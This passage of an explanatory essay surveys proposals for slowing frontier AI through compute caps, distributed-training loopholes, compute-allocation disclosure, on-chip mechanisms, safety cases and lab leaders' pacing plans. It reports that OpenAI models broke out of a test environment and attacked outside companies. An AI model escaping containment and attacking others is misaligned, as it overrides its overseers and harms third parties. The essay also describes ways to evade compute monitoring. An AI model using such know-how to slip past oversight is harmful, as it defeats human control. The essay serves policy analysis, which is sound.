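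Some evidence suggests that a cap would also slow improvement in algorithms. Earlier work suggested that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without individual improvements and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. To match an LSTM, the transformer needed about an eighth of the compute at a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth at a higher one. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from methods that save more compute as training runs grow.

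Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, in total, algorithms became less than a hundred times more efficient at small scale in those eleven years. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would last more than a decade. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters, far below the scale of a 10^24 FLOP run, and they studied pretraining only up to 2023, before reasoning models. Their results make the slow end of Barnett's range more plausible under a cap, but a government would be unwise to count on them.

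Automated research could shorten the slowdown. The draft allows people to keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. If inference alone can produce better algorithms, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as interview human researchers.

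Countries outside the agreement could further shorten the time it remains effective. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries would last a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

### Training on many small clusters

A cap is easiest to enforce if large training runs need large clusters. They usually do, because internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer before sharing results, so they rely less on fast connections.

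In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. That comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times MIRI's monitoring threshold. The company used up to 14 machines at once, spread over three continents, each with eight H100s. MIRI's rules would not require registering a single machine of that size.

The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so a secret run like this would break the rules, but inspectors would still have to notice it. One cluster of 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while ten could reach it in six months if they lost no efficiency. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in six months would take a thousand clusters, so splitting up a run threatens MIRI's low cap more than it would a cap near today's frontier.

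Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the registration threshold, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. Capable adversaries might evade the traffic checks, and a lower threshold would bring inspections closer to covering ordinary users.

### What happens when the limit ends?

Critics of a pause worry about a compute overhang, in which computing power builds up during the pause and developers use it all at once afterwards. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this argument in a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that a pause would make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely. A jump would be dangerous because researchers would have little chance to study the models in between and learn from their failures.

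How large the overhang gets depends on the type of limit:

| Limit | What builds up | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chip quota | Better methods and chip designs, but fewer chips | Growth resumes as factories expand |
| Compute reserve | Chips in government hands | The government can release them gradually |
| Data-centre moratorium | Better methods, and possibly unsold chips | Companies must build before they can use more chips |
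| Training cap | Better methods, and chips that companies use for inference | Companies can quickly switch those chips to training |
| Training cap with research restrictions | Chips, but fewer new methods | Companies can still scale up, with less efficient methods |

A training cap carries the most risk because it could lead to a sudden jump in training compute when it ends. Suppose the largest training run would normally grow fivefold a year, roughly the recent trend in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and governments freeze its size for two years. If companies keep buying chips at the old rate to serve their customers, they can train a model with 25 times the compute the cap allowed as soon as it is lifted. They would return to the old trend almost at once, without having trained the intermediate models.

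One reply is that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for frontier training. If the capacity available for a single run only doubled each year, the jump when the cap ended would be fourfold instead of 25-fold, and developers would remain about 14 months behind the old path. How far purchases would fall depends on demand for inference, which would probably stay high as long as people found existing models useful.

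Safety researchers would also have had two extra years, even if the overhang eliminated the rest of the delay. The extra time helps if they can make progress with existing models, but it helps less if the worst problems appear only in stronger ones.

Governments could also avoid a jump by raising the cap in steps. In the example above, a cap raised fivefold every six months would catch up with the available hardware after two years, and inspectors could test each new generation of models before the next increase. David Manheim, who supported a moratorium in the 2023 debate, wanted lasting international rules instead of a brief halt. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, likewise prefers restraint that continues at each new level of capability, with standards that developers can meet. MIRI's draft treaty would reduce the overhang by letting its council limit yearly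 chip production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave.

### Deciding when to lift it

Lifting restrictions in steps still requires someone to decide when to take each step. Finke examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set specific criteria for ending their restrictions altogether. Most only explain how a dissatisfied country can leave.

A fixed end date for a compute limit is easy to verify, but AI may be no safer by then, and developers who expect the date can prepare to scale up. Governments could instead keep the limit until experts agree that the risks have fallen, but governments might then disagree about who counts as an expert and which risks matter. They could also end the limit after a period without serious AI incidents. But anyone who wanted to prolong it could cause an incident on purpose, and a good record with existing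 models is weak evidence about the safety of stronger ones.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If governments couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Scher and colleagues set no date, but suggest waiting until alignment researchers have a record of success over many years and experts agree that the methods work on superintelligent systems. They would also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored development project.

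Carlsmith warns against demanding too much safety before building superintelligence, because people face other dangers while they wait. On Carlsmith's rough figures, about 0.75% of people die each year, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove those risks, another year's delay must cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years, but perhaps not for decades.

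The proposals also differ on how quickly a country may withdraw. Finke would require four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre build has taken so far, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft gives the period as twelve months, during which the other members could make sure the departing country was unable to build superintelligence.

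The cap would also need regular review during Finke's five-year term. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would be 243 times as efficient by the end of the term. A developer could then stay within an unchanged cap of 10^24 FLOP and train a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods.

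## Can governments gain oversight of compute without also building a brake?

A cap on training compute works only if inspectors know where the chips are and what people are running on them. A regulator who wants only oversight needs the same information. Barnett therefore argues that governments need largely the same infrastructure to steer or slow AI as to halt it.

Oversight of compute would require most of the hardware measures needed for a brake. To be sure developers had reported every large training run, a government would want most of the chip tracking and monitoring in MIRI's draft treaty, which is the basis for Barnett's plan for a halt. It wouldn't need the treaty's ban on large runs or its limits on research, but those are mainly legal changes that a government could make fairly quickly once it had the monitoring.

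A government can, however, stop AI development with less equipment than it needs to oversee it. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the US government could order a temporary pause with almost no preparation, for instance by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Lifland and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. Good monitoring would also let governments slow development by a chosen amount and check that nobody is cheating.

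Barnett allows an exception for governments that will accept much less certainty. They could rely on legal liability, or on companies reporting results under their own safety frameworks, as California's SB 53 requires. A court can make a company pay for harm even if no one metered its chips. So oversight without a brake is possible, and some governments already have a weak form of it.

Liability comes after the harm, though, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to keep liability but says it can't ensure safety alone. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage and agrees with it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A government that began to doubt companies' reports would also want a way to check them, which would bring it back to monitoring.

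### Tracking what companies do with their chips

Larsen and Dean (2026), also at the AI Futures Project, offer the most concrete plan for such checks in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want to delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress speeds up sharply.

First, each company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, the type of chip and how long it ran. The company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Staff and AI classifiers would then separate capabilities research from everything else. Capabilities research covers anything that helps make models more capable, such as training, experiments and generating data. The company would publish the share of compute that went to each use, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

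None of this slows anyone down. The brake is a second step, in which companies move compute out of capabilities research. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

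They roughly estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research also allows more research as a company buys more chips. Cutting that share from 64% to 15% initially reduces research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total compute doubled every year, research compute would return to its old level in just over two years.

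Classification is the hardest part, because work that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. Larsen and Dean would count such mixed work as capabilities research, but admit that they have no precise definition. In the longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company could run research on outside chips, or label it as something else. Dean and Larsen think more auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% might really be using 21%.

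Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects the company classed as non-capabilities work. They would eventually put the figures in companies' financial disclosures, or have regulators require them, so that false reporting carries real penalties.

Even rules that don't mention compute may need these accounts. If a law forbade a company to use its newest model for AI research, the company could still do so on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore argues that disclosure is necessary to verify nearly all limits on what goes into AI research. A government could require disclosure without restricting compute, but it would be measuring exactly what a brake would restrict.

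A government could also use the figures on compute use to redirect compute without slowing AI progress. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the company moves compute from customers to safety research, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In Gan's baseline, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk was lower to begin with. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research reduced the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

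That would be good news for anyone who wants oversight without a slowdown, but the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so we can't use it to estimate what a long slowdown would achieve. It also assumes how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody knows. The result still raises an awkward question for Larsen and Dean, because in their example 45 points of compute leave capabilities research and 32 of them go to customers.

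### What can the hardware do today?

Company logs would be easier to trust if the chips could confirm them. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its firmware that reports, verifies or restricts how the chip is used. Ansari rated 20 technical mechanisms in April 2026, some of them in chips and others in data centres or cloud companies' records. The ratings for monitoring show how far along the work is:

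| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable now | Miss privately owned data centres |
| Software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity | Deployable now if the cloud company cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from, say, a climate simulation |
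| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split work among several providers |
| Operation counters built into chips | Needs research and development | No working prototypes suitable for governance |

The recognition software identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs when no one was trying to evade it. An H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and owners can access them through the firmware.

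One design for a tamper-resistant counter would put about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The blocks would hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip would need a valid licence to keep running. The same blocks would both measure and limit the chip's use, so a government couldn't install the counter without also installing a brake.

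Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. The features a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and built-in enforcement, are the least mature. Ansari suggests aiming for chips that reveal tampering, because tamper-proof chips may not be achievable. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. For the next several years, then, a government that wanted to stop a training run would mostly have to order the company or its cloud provider to stop it.

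### Brakes that engage only when needed

Some proposals would let development continue until a particular danger appears. AI companies began writing such "if-then" commitments into their safety policies in 2023. If a model reached a dangerous capability, the company would stop until it had suitable safeguards. Anthropic's first policy included a promise to pause training in that situation, but the company dropped it as a unilateral commitment in February 2026.

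A popular version of oversight in late 2026 relies on safety cases. An AI company must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If it can't, it must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns, so the same procedure provides both oversight and a brake.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that pacing AI with safety cases would work. Nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of serious damage is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. The procedure might also stop a company too late, and it would do little to prevent theft of the company's research. Lifland and colleagues had been more hopeful in August. They thought a risk limit enforced by independent assessors could be the best system if run well, because it would slow companies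 most when the danger was greatest.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes if-then rules for automated AI research. Officials would decide in advance which activities were too risky. If research reached that level of risk, they would encourage companies to move staff and compute into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. IFP expects AI could still improve much faster than it does today. In the meantime, it wants the government to prepare, for instance by helping to build a data centre whose workloads outsiders can fully verify.

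Many people inside the companies want the option of a brake too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and IFP later put the number at over 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let people control the speed of automated AI development. The statement doesn't mention compute, call for an immediate slowdown, or specify when to use a brake.

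### What Amodei and other lab leaders propose

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to this straight away. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI. Current models are far more useful for that, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

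*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of AI development by making a company wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will start with an experimental 14-day delay, which could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

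The waiting period restricts which model researchers may use but doesn't limit how much compute they have. Amodei does want to limit China's compute through export controls. For American companies, Lifland (2026) describes him in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* as preferring to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, whereas Lifland would cap research compute. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, which is a brake even without a FLOP limit.

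Other leaders have moved in the same direction. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. IFP also counts Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, among those open to managing the pace.

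Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points out that people can endorse pacing without defending any particular way of doing it. Antitrust law might also prevent AI companies from agreeing among themselves to pause, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

Evaluators might also need enforcement power behind them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Without that backing, evaluators could see everything a company does but couldn't make it change course.

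### Are small steps worth taking?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that we are six model generations away from an AI that its makers can no longer stop. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, on the generous assumption that no progress happens during each wait. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months.

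Lifland's model gives smaller numbers. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic delayed a pretraining run by six weeks without stopping its other research, and Lifland thinks this gained only a few days. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest Häggström is right about the size of the step.

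Barnett raises a deeper objection to starting small. A few GPUs can run a finished model, so once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch even small clusters. No country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett considers developing such a model almost impossible to reverse, and warns that governments may not recognise the point of no return. A waiting period begins after training, so the dangerous model could already exist by then.

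This is a strong argument against relying on waiting periods but a much weaker one against early monitoring, which Barnett recommends. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible but still supports the 14-day wait, partly because it gives companies practice at pacing. Amodei rejects a full stop because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop, however, if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. Häggström answers that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

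Researchers also disagree about how much time the United States has to spare. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at about four to eight months, but think China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and could use it to run more AI researchers.

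### Who would control the brake?

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, object to any brake. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. IFP answers that compute taken from the riskiest research could help people sooner if companies used it to run existing models or build medical tools. This argument holds for benefits that today's AI can deliver, but not for cures that need a more capable model.

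Open-source advocates worry more about who would be allowed to build and share models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng opposed the 2023 pause. A strict regime would justify that concern. Barnett treats the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, so a government that accepted his argument would have to restrict what developers publish. If such a model got out, the government would have to monitor small operators too. Barnett would reply that restraint now, while frontier training still needs huge clusters, is the best way to avoid this.

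Dean and Larsen's plan also gives some basis for the fear of surveillance. A company's log of customer requests would include an account identifier, the model used and, unless the customer had a no-retention agreement, the transcript. The public would see only totals, and companies already keep many such records. But an official who gained access to the full log could learn a great deal about how people use AI.

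Large companies could also use regulation to keep out small ones. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. He also said that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because it needs so much compute.

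Exemptions protect small companies, but officials could still misuse their power over large ones. Sastry, Heim and colleagues doubted in 2024 that anyone should control the pace of a whole field. IFP shares some of this concern and wants to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. Lifland and colleagues think simple compute rules would be harder to misuse than safety cases. If every frontier company must keep capabilities research below the same share of its compute, officials can't easily single out a company they dislike. Safety cases require officials to judge risk, and bias in those judgements is hard to prove.

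Officials would still be drawn into these decisions if no brake were built. The Trump administration has publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that it improvised regulation twice that summer because it feared cyberattacks, first over models from Anthropic and then over models from OpenAI. Without government action, the companies set the pace themselves, and Karpf doubts that they can restrain an industry they profit from.
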